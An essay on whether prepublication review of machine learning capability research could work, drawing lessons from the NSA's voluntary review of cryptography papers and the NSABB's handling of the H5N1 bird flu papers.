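# Could Prepublication Review of Machine Learning Capability Research Work in Practice?

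## What prepublication review would mean for machine learning

In prepublication review, someone other than the authors checks a research result for potential harm before it becomes public. The reviewer can ask for changes, a delay or secrecy. Governments and journals have tried this with papers on cryptography and virology. Machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, mostly publish without such review. Some people who worry about where AI is heading have asked whether that should change and whether review could work.

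The case for prepublication review is that nobody can recall an idea once other people have read it. A method that makes one group's AI system more capable will often do the same for anyone who copies it, whether that is a hospital or a fraud ring. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave an early description of "pre-publication risk assessment" for AI, which means working out what would happen if a capability became widely available, then deciding whether to publish it and how much of it. They suggested exploring the idea, and wondered whether it was premature.

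Researchers disagreed about prepublication review from the start. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a group of AI companies and civil society organizations, held a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes an unscientific poll of 20 researchers that went with the exercise. One sizeable group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, a second thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles.

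### What counts as a capability result

Capability research is work whose main result is that AI systems can do more, or need fewer resources to reach a given ability. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or to find and reduce the harm those systems can do.

Some capability results are new architectures, meaning new ways to arrange the calculations inside a model. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Earlier translation systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer relates all the words to one another at once, so chips can do the work in parallel and training takes less time. Its inventors presented it as a better way to translate English into German and French.

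Other results save computing power during training. An optimizer is the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. AdamW is the usual choice, and Muon is a newer alternative. In the tests in *Muon* (2025), models trained with Muon reached a given error level with 48 to 52 percent of the computation that AdamW needed. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a smaller advantage, with Muon needing 10 to 15 percent less training text. In the small language models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon did better when both methods saw the same data, but AdamW did better when both ran for the same amount of time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of its training time. Despite these mixed results, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon, citing faster and more stable training in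 *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Researchers can also get more from a finished model. It may solve harder problems if it writes out its reasoning first, can run code, or gets a short extra round of training on well-chosen examples. This work overlaps with safety research, since people who test a model for dangerous abilities have to draw those abilities out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, with the warning that methods for eliciting more of them could be sensitive to share.

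### Ideas, code and weights

A machine learning project usually produces a paper that explains an idea and code that carries it out. Often it also produces model weights, the learned numbers, sometimes billions of them, that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, explains that the field generally expects authors to release code and models along with the paper, so that others can check the result and build on it.

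Brundage and colleagues place what researchers can release on a scale of openness, from a rough idea, through pseudocode (an outline of a program that people can read but computers cannot run), to source code and a trained model with tutorials. The less researchers share, the more skill and computing power both criminals and legitimate users need to reproduce the capability.

Prepublication review would be concerned more with ideas and methods than with the release of finished models, and ideas are harder to keep secret. A company can keep a large file of weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, but an idea may fit on a page. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, summarised their whole version of Muon in one short numbered procedure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how countries could check that others were obeying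 limits on AI research, lists among the difficulties that algorithmic secrets are often "small pieces of knowledge".

### How it differs from peer review

Machine learning already has peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper's scientific merit and advise a conference whether to accept it. Shevlane observes that risks to society have no particular role in the field's ordinary publishing arrangements, although some conferences have experimented with ethics checks.

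NIPS (2017), the conference now called NeurIPS, put its reviews of the Transformer paper online, and they illustrate what peer reviewers look for. One reviewer thought the paper a clear accept and spent a lot of time reimplementing the method. Another wanted significance tests and asked about a split arrow in a diagram. A third found the paper easy to follow and hoped for a longer version. None of them mentioned possible harm, and nobody had asked them to. The first reviewer expected the work to have a significant impact on language research "almost instantly", which is a reason to accept a paper in peer review but would have been a warning sign to a reviewer whose job was to slow AI progress.

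Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A company that vets papers for trade secrets rather than for danger may hold back a harmless result and let a dangerous one through.

It also matters that the reviewer is not the author, because no one else can check a research group's private decision to withhold its own result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee whose members sign a public log review decisions to withhold parts of safety research. Weightier claims would also need a named outside reviewer, even when the work comes from a company, and decisions could be appealed to a new committee. Review of capability research would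 need some way to address the same problem, since a company could claim that a result is too dangerous to publish when it wants to keep it private for other reasons.

### Misuse and acceleration

People who favour review want to prevent one or both of two harms. The first is misuse, where someone reads the paper and uses it to hurt others. Brundage and colleagues give the example of software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which a fraudster could use to trick that person's relatives or colleagues. Such work is dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm. The US government has a narrower category for the life sciences, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers work that people could readily misuse to do serious harm.

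The other harm is that a paper may speed up AI progress across the whole field, so that developers reach dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. This can happen even if no reader has bad intentions. Brundage and colleagues put such system-level threats, including a "race to the bottom" on safety between competitors, outside the scope of their report. Scher's study is concerned with these threats. It assumes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, including prepublication review. Organisations likely to do forbidden research would have to submit their results to inspectors before publishing.

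Not everyone considers acceleration a harm. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will see the delay as the harm, and even supporters of limits partly agree. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, argues that safer development is probably worth some loss of speed, but accepts that restrictions would delay AI's benefits along with its risks.

The Transformer shows how much the two harms can differ. A reviewer looking for misuse in 2017 would have seen a translation system, with little apparent reason to object, yet the Transformer had an enormous effect on the field. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without each of several inventions, then extrapolated to the amounts of computing that developers used in 2023. They estimated that the improvements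 they could account for cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 3,360, relative to an older design called the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a later correction to how developers divide computing between bigger models and more data contributed 3.7. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer alone makes up about 72 percent of the total and the two together make up 88 percent.

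Those figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (individual weights). But the extrapolation would have to be badly wrong for any other invention on the list to rank above the Transformer.

Preventing misuse and limiting acceleration call for different kinds of review. To prevent misuse, a reviewer would look for work such as voice cloning or automated hacking and try to keep it from people with bad intentions and perhaps modest skills. To limit acceleration, a reviewer would look for papers on architectures and optimizers, which are central to the field, and would worry most about well-funded laboratories reading them. Those laboratories are the most likely to discover the same ideas themselves. They may also gain the most from them, because Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the biggest improvements help more as computing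 budgets grow.

### Five steps that all have to work

A review scheme has to get five things right, whichever harm it targets, and failure at any one of them defeats it. Even if each of the first four succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the scheme would keep only about 41 percent of dangerous results secret. The fifth determines whether keeping them secret was worth the trouble.

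1. The paper has to reach the reviewer. Muon would have slipped past a conference. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to varunneal, the pen name of a researcher who writes about the method. Keller Jordan, the lead author of the original write-up of Muon, distrusts papers about optimizers: "I only trust speedruns." The Transformer did go through a conference, but by then, as one of its reviewers remarked, many people were already trying to replicate it. Scher accepts that researchers in high-risk areas would have to stop working semi-publicly, for instance in open code repositories.

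2. The reviewer has to recognise the danger. This depends partly on the base rate, the share of all papers that are in fact dangerous before any review. If it is very low, even a careful reviewer will raise mostly false alarms. The evidence in front of the reviewer may also be too small in scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the computing levels of 2017, and it kept growing as budgets rose. No experiment that the inventors could afford would have shown its full size.

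3. A decision other than "publish" has to be available. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that authors can vary what they release, when, and to whom. An embargo is a fixed period during which a finished result stays unpublished. In a staged release, the authors publish in steps, from the least usable form to the most, and watch for harm as they go. Restricted access means giving the sensitive part only to vetted people. Someone also needs the authority to insist. A conference can reject a paper, but the authors can still post it on their own website. An employer has more control over its staff. A government could go further and order the authors not to publish, which lawyers call prior restraint, if the law allowed it.

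4. The result then has to stay secret. Leakage is the spread of a withheld result from the people who hold it, through talk, job moves, products, copying or theft. Several guests at the Partnership on AI dinner doubted that a company could keep a large AI development quiet, and Leibowicz and colleagues add that news leaks sometimes push an organisation into a decision about publication before it is ready.

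5. The delay has to be worth more than it costs. Secrecy that holds perfectly still runs out when another group reaches the same result without learning it from the first, which is called independent rediscovery. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest that a decision not to publish may only hold back similar work for a few months or years, so reviewers should ask what that time would allow. The wait may be short for many methods. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a limit of eight H100s, a common AI chip, would have ruled out only about half of them. That count covers published experiments and leaves out failed attempts, but it suggests that a great many groups could afford to stumble on the same idea. Meanwhile defenders and safety researchers go without the result too, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that secrecy can concentrate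 power in a few wealthy groups and nations. Against misuse, a delay pays only if someone uses it to build a defence. Against acceleration, the lost time is the whole point, and it is worth something only if safety work catches up in the meantime.

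## What happened when the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

In 1981, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began a trial of prepublication review by inviting academics to send it their papers on cryptography, the science of secret codes. The NSA breaks foreign governments' codes and protects the American government's. Until the 1970s, few people outside the agency studied cryptography. Then businesses began to move money and private records between computers, and university researchers started working on how to protect these transfers.

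In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which British government mathematicians had already invented in secret. Until then, two people who wanted to write in code had to share a secret key beforehand. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) compares the new method to a mailbox with two combinations. Anyone may have the combination for putting messages in, but only the owner has the one for taking them out. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy for a computer, but recovering them from the result is very hard.

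According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the NSA feared that published papers would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their old ones, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. The NSA also valued delaying publication because coding equipment stayed in use for decades. Some of the equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines that would stay in service until 2030. A paper that made such equipment obsolete even a few years early would cost a lot.

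### Letters, secrecy orders and grants

The NSA first tried to control research funding, claiming in 1975 that only it could fund work on cryptography (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, found no basis for the claim. But in May 1977 an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, on the condition that the NSF could ignore any objection that came without reasons.

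Early review of this kind missed the most important proposal. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed several of the people involved and drew on declassified documents, reports that the NSA read and approved the grant application whose funds Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University, that publishing cryptography papers could break weapons export laws. His letter gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but added, "if you're found guilty, we can't pay your fine". Two of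 Hellman's students had planned to present their own work. On the lawyer's advice, they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had a permanent job, presented it for them.

The inventors of RSA at MIT stopped mailing out their paper until lawyers had reviewed the matter. The government took no action against anyone, and a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written his letter on his own initiative. A private letter had still briefly interrupted the spread of a major result.

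The government then issued official secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered Davida not to tell anyone except federal agents how the device worked, or he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order did not mention a reason, an end date, or a way to appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests, the Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October.

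Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become director of the NSA in the summer of 1977, explained both decisions to *Science*. He said Davida's order was a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no internal way to challenge it. In the case of the scrambler, the agency's reviewers disagreed, and Inman himself chose secrecy on the principle that "we should err on the side of national security". A security agency has a reason to err this way, because it takes the blame if it lets a dangerous invention through, while a needless order mostly harms the inventor. In these two cases the inventors got their rights back after they complained in the newspapers, which is a poor way to handle appeals.

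Inman then looked for a better legal tool, something like the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government treat privately developed nuclear weapons information as secret. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration did not want to interfere with academic freedom. In a speech in January 1979, Inman suggested that any limits on publication should cover only a central core of critical information, with the burden of proof on the government and review by a court. By March 1980 he was telling Congress that he did not think regulation would work unless the researchers had agreed to it.

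That summer the agency objected to two more grant proposals, one from Adleman and one from Rivest. It told the NSF that openly publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security. Inman telephoned Adleman and offered NSA funding for the work. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify it, so he held out for NSF money.

The NSF awarded Adleman a grant in December 1980 with a review clause. He had to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might need classification, let it see the material before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. If the government classified the result, he had to help secure his notes. MIT objected to this language for Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF negotiated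 wording they could both accept.

The sixty-day limit protected the author from an endless review. But the clause only worked if the author, who wanted to publish, judged a result to be sensitive and reported it.

### The voluntary scheme

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. The group had nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, and first met in March 1980. It never sought security clearances, so the NSA could not show its members the evidence that publication did harm. The agency's lawyer asked them to accept the harm on faith, at least provisionally. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint and to decide later whether they wanted one.

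They first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, with the NSA defining what counted as cryptography. They rejected this, partly because they could not assess how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. A draft from September 1980 was still "largely, but not completely, voluntary", according to a description quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations. That draft would have allowed an advisory committee to recommend that the government try to stop a paper from being published. The final version was entirely voluntary.

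The group approved a two-year trial in January 1981. It was meant to work like this:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, chose the topics it wanted to see, and invited authors to send in papers on them.
2. An author who was willing sent the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returned it promptly. It could propose changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain why as far as it could.
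4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people. The NSA's director appointed two of them and the president's science adviser appointed three.
5. The author could still refuse, and the journal could still print the paper.

Landau explains in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that members of the appeal panel would have top security clearance, so they could hear the NSA's real reasons, but that the agency did not have to follow their advice. The author did not have to follow the NSA's advice either.

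The promise to explain was also hard to keep. Before the Meyer letter, Hellman had tried to avoid conflict with the agency by asking which areas of research he should stay out of, but its staff would not tell him. Their refusal is understandable, since a list of forbidden topics would have shown foreign governments where to look. Any reviewer who relies on secret knowledge will have this problem, and authors will have to take some requests on trust.

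Davida, who represented the IEEE's Computer Society on the study group, was the only member to dissent from its report. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had made the same point to Congress, saying that microprocessors had made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine. He also thought that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA might cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He believed that the public gained more from open research than the agency lost, and that the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of everyone else.

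Other scientists shared some of these objections. A panel advising the NSF wrote in July 1981 that the scheme was "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to make American researchers less able and less willing to stay at the front of the field. The professional societies were lukewarm. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had done so. The American Mathematical Society passed on the NSA's requests without endorsing them.

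### Two papers out of 46

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged that two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing about two years after the group's recommendations, gives a lower total of 35 papers and says the NSA suggested "minor changes" to two. On either count, the agency had concerns about roughly one paper in twenty. This is only a rough guide to the base rate in cryptography at the time, because authors chose what to submit and those who expected trouble could withhold their papers from review.

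It is hard to say how many researchers stayed away. The NSA received 46 papers in a year or two, a substantial share for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, though some may have come from places such as MIT, which were sending their work to the NSA anyway. Pierce concludes that the voluntary system "has failed", and quotes a contemporary account in which researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Pierce is right that the system could not guarantee review of every paper, but "ignored" seems too strong. The NSA responded to the researchers who stayed away by threatening to enforce stricter laws, much as Davida had feared.

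The NSA had its own complaints. It disliked the precedent that a voluntary system set. It thought it dangerous for an author to submit a paper to the agency and a journal at the same time, since the journal's reviewers might read it before the agency had decided. Most of all, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would get past review and do serious damage. It expected this risk to grow as more people entered the field.

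This seems to me the most serious weakness of the scheme, and the history of RSA supports the agency's point. When a few results matter far more than all the others, as the Transformer did in machine learning, a reviewer can see nearly every paper and still miss most of the danger. Researchers who make a breakthrough also have the strongest reasons to publish quickly rather than volunteer for a delay.

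The trial was supposed to last two years, but it was still running after fourteen, according to USACM (1994), a report by a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery's US policy committee. The NSA had made few requests. Most of those the panel describes were for small changes, but some authors did not publish because the NSA asked them not to. The panel saw no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) does not mention the unpublished papers but otherwise agrees. It relies on the 1994 report, so it adds little independent evidence. Neither report gives a new total for the number of papers.

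Inman remembered the ending differently. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the system for about a decade before it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The accounts could both be true if the procedure officially remained in place after most authors had stopped using it, as can happen with a voluntary scheme.

### Did the review make any difference?

Supporters of review can find a fair amount of evidence in this history. Researchers who had been furious in 1978 were cooperating a few years later, and most of them got their papers back without trouble. When Shamir and his colleagues received a secrecy order on a patent application, the NSA apparently helped get it lifted, and Shamir publicly thanked the agency. Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship suggest that it works better when its demands are modest. Pierce notes that American newspapers generally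 complied with a narrow code of wartime practices in the 1940s. A First World War system had been largely ineffective because nonparticipating publications printed the information, and a 1954 attempt to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad was no more effective.

The NSA's goal was to keep strong cryptography away from foreign governments, not cooperation itself. Review could not have withheld the main ideas, because they were public before the scheme existed. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and its inventors received 7,000 requests after offering a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. By 1991, Apple, IBM and Microsoft were among the customers for RSA's digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

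Strong cryptography spread more slowly than the agency had feared. Inman recalled that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, but he did not credit secrecy. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who use good encryption often make mistakes that leave their messages readable.

The NSA also had stronger tools than review. One was its influence over the Data Encryption Standard, an encryption method that the government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. According to the agency's own history, it tried to persuade IBM, which designed the method, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to search. Another tool was export rules. The National Research Council reports that as late as 1996, most encryption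 products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the government's list of munitions. Those rules also led to court cases about publishing encryption code. Through its influence over standards, exports and research funding, the agency could affect which products people used, regardless of what journals published.

I think the sceptical reading is closer to the truth, although review did have some effect. Some authors withheld papers, and outsiders cannot tell what was in them. Perhaps one would have done real damage. But there is no public evidence that the scheme prevented a serious harm, and it never had to stop a determined author from publishing a major breakthrough. We can learn from its record that researchers will put up with a light review that rarely requires anything of them, but much less about whether they would accept a demanding one.

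### What open publication gave back

The NSA worried about what foreign governments would gain. Hellman replied, in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, that the country would also lose something if businesses had no good codes. Landau describes a real case from a few years earlier, when the Soviet Union used intercepted telephone calls to the Department of Agriculture to help it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973. The case for secrecy included a similar worry. Wallerstein lists the possibility that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with data, and notes that strong commercial encryption would be one defence.

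Later events mostly favoured Hellman. Most security protocols in regular use are now built on public-key cryptography and digital signatures, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*. The NSA's own history centre published that article because the agency had added Diffie to its Hall of Honor in 2020. By the late 1990s, the agency had already shifted to supporting looser export controls on cryptography, and *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency's defensive branch had been quietly working to make domestic communications more secure.

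Inman also changed his mind. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect company secrets as well as government ones. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's designs as an example of the harm weak security outside government can do. In the 1970s the NSA had considered the intelligence it might lose but had hardly noticed the computers that would soon need protecting. Inman learned of that need only when he went to California and asked the researchers why they were so interested in codes.

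Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have done most of what he did, but that in the heat of the argument he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. He could have been wrong about something as bad as nuclear weapons. This is a decent argument for having someone other than the author review a paper, even though Hellman turned out to be right.

### Why cryptography was an easy case

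Wallerstein warned in 1982 that other fields might not be able to copy the arrangement because cryptography was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a small office could read all of them. Most of the researchers worked with one another, so a few meetings could reach much of the field. Machine learning is far too large for a small office to read every paper or for a few meetings to reach much of the field.

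The NSA was also an unusually good reviewer, because it used cryptography every day and knew more about it than the people it was reviewing. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea public research had produced so far, usually some years earlier. Even so, the agency missed the importance of Rivest's first proposal. In machine learning, the people most likely to have a similar lead over public research work for AI companies, so they would often be reviewing their employers' competitors.

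Wallerstein's last condition was that few papers caused a problem. The NSA could let nearly everything through, which made researchers more willing to tolerate the occasional request. Review intended to prevent the misuse of AI might achieve something similar if it covered only a narrow list of dangerous abilities, but review intended to slow AI progress could not, because reviewers would have to object to much of the field's central work.

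## What happened when virology papers were reviewed for danger

Before 2001, governments worried about biological weapons mostly restricted who could keep or ship dangerous microbes, and left journals alone. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes how this changed. Early in 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had added a gene to mousepox, a mouse virus, and that the altered virus killed many of the mice, including vaccinated ones. Other scientists worried that somebody could do the same with smallpox. In October, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to several public figures in the United States.

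The US government responded by spending billions of dollars on defences against bioterrorism, much of it for research on dangerous germs, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. So the government was funding much more of this research just as officials began to worry about what biologists might publish.

Biologists hoped to write their own rules before anyone else did. In early 2003, 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed to modify or reject a paper if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". Later that year a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved a closer look. People call its work the Fink report, after the geneticist who chaired it, Gerald Fink. The experiments were those that would:

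- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one harmful
- help it spread more easily
- change which species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- make it usable as a weapon

The Fink report recommended that local safety committees check these experiments before they began. It also recommended a national board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, managed the board. In 2007 the NSABB proposed the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC) and a framework for handling it. Scientists would identify such work themselves, and their institutions would then assess the risks. Scientists resisted new paperwork, and by late 2011 the government still had not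 officially responded to the proposal.

The NIH occasionally sent the board a paper to review, although this was not formally its job. The first two, in 2005, dealt with the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed millions of people. The board recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later became its acting chair, said he wished the board had had more time, because a different decision might have influenced policy.

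### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that began devastating poultry in 1997. It can kill people but does not spread easily among them, and health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. In 2006 an NIH panel recommended research on how that could happen. The NIH then funded several projects, including one by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

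Keim later said they should have. The projects fell into at least two of the Fink report's classes, since they aimed to change which animals the virus infected and how easily it spread. A reviewer could have seen this in the proposals, years before there was a paper.

Both groups had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier presented his results at a major conference in Malta in September 2011, so the audience knew that such a virus could be made, and roughly how he had made it, before any biosecurity reviewer had read his manuscript.

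On 12 October, eight members of the NSABB received both manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined in, along with about two dozen advisers. They spent five and a half weeks on the decision, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of censoring a paper, but decided not to "put a recipe out there" because the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, supported the research but kept reminding his colleagues that they could not take a paper back once it was published.

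On 21 November the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended a restriction before. The US health department accepted the advice in late December. Around the same time, about 40 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work. The pause lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

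### Why restricted access failed

Almost everyone disliked the plan. "The government hated it because they couldn't figure out how to do it," Keim said. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy provided only for open publication or classification. Classifying work done in ordinary university laboratories was hardly practical.

Sharing the details abroad was even harder. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for this quickly. Export rules can limit who in another country may receive sensitive technical information, and a freedom-of-information law might force a foreign health agency to release details it had promised to protect.

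The redaction also caused a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of argument, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed to share flu viruses and information about them. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw the redaction as the United States keeping useful information from them. If they had stopped sending virus samples in response, everyone would have been less prepared for a pandemic.

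These are serious obstacles, but they mostly show that nobody could build a restricted-access system in a few weeks during an international dispute. Keim and several other board members still thought restricted access would have been the best option. Even after the board changed its advice, all its members agreed on the need for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them. Anyone who wants this option for machine learning papers would have to decide who qualifies for access, and under which countries' laws, before the first difficult paper arrives.

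### The reversal

In February 2012 the WHO held a closed meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented new data and explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not realised. The participants recommended full publication, and the NIH asked the NSABB to reconsider.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised manuscripts for two hours, then questioned the authors. Officials had by then in effect ruled out redaction, so members could only recommend for or against publishing each paper. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved a milder virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

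NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not let anyone cause harm soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could help health officials watch for worrying changes in wild viruses and choose which vaccines to prepare, and they feared that international cooperation would suffer if the United States withheld the results. They added the condition that the paper leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus with both properties.

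The six dissenters saw the same data, but to them Fouchier's viruses looked as harmful as the natural strain they came from, so they considered the paper dangerous as written. They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in the wild might change in other ways, and looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not spot a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

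The dissenters had a strong point about surveillance, since a warning sign is of little use to someone who cannot look for it in time. The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. More experiments might have settled that question, but they could have produced more dangerous information. According to Keim, even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy.

Osterholm thought the meeting had been unfair. In a leaked letter, he complained that it was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". According to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, his main objections were that most of the experts who spoke did similar research and had an interest in the result, and that the organisers did not invite the independent scientists he had suggested. He also objected that nobody who worked on the front line of flu surveillance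 spoke, although surveillance was the main benefit that supporters claimed. Osterholm warned that Fouchier had already mentioned a further finding that could raise the same problem. The NSABB's director at the NIH disagreed with his complaints.

The board's relationship with the NIH was awkward because the NIH managed the board, had paid for the flu research and funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the possible effect of his vote on his funding had crossed his mind, but said he voted according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH funds research on infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". Fauci may well have been right, but reviewers who depend on the funder of the work will find it hard to convince outsiders that they are independent.

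The board's members received new information, and the milder of the two viruses turned out to be an easy case, so pressure alone may not explain their decision. But their preferred option became unavailable at the same time, so we can't tell from the vote on Fouchier's paper how many of the 12 thought full publication was the best outcome and how many only preferred it to no publication.

### What the journals found

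Most papers never go near a national board, so in practice the journals do the reviewing. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the more thorough systems. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its 16 journals handle a manuscript:

1. Software searches it for worrying words and phrases, including the names of microbes and toxins that the US government restricts.
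2. People also go through a set of questions about how someone could misuse the work.
3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the manuscript, and may ask a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

As of February 2023, the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript because of such concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial. Rappert cites an earlier sample of 16,000 manuscripts, of which only three went on to extra biosecurity review.

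Other organisations found little more. The publisher of *Nature* flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for being dangerous. By the end of 2006, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, had picked out three grant applications for extra scrutiny and decided that none was a concern on balance. It flagged two more between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down because the science was not good enough. The journals' rates are far below the NSA's one in twenty, but the NSA had asked for papers on topics that interested it.

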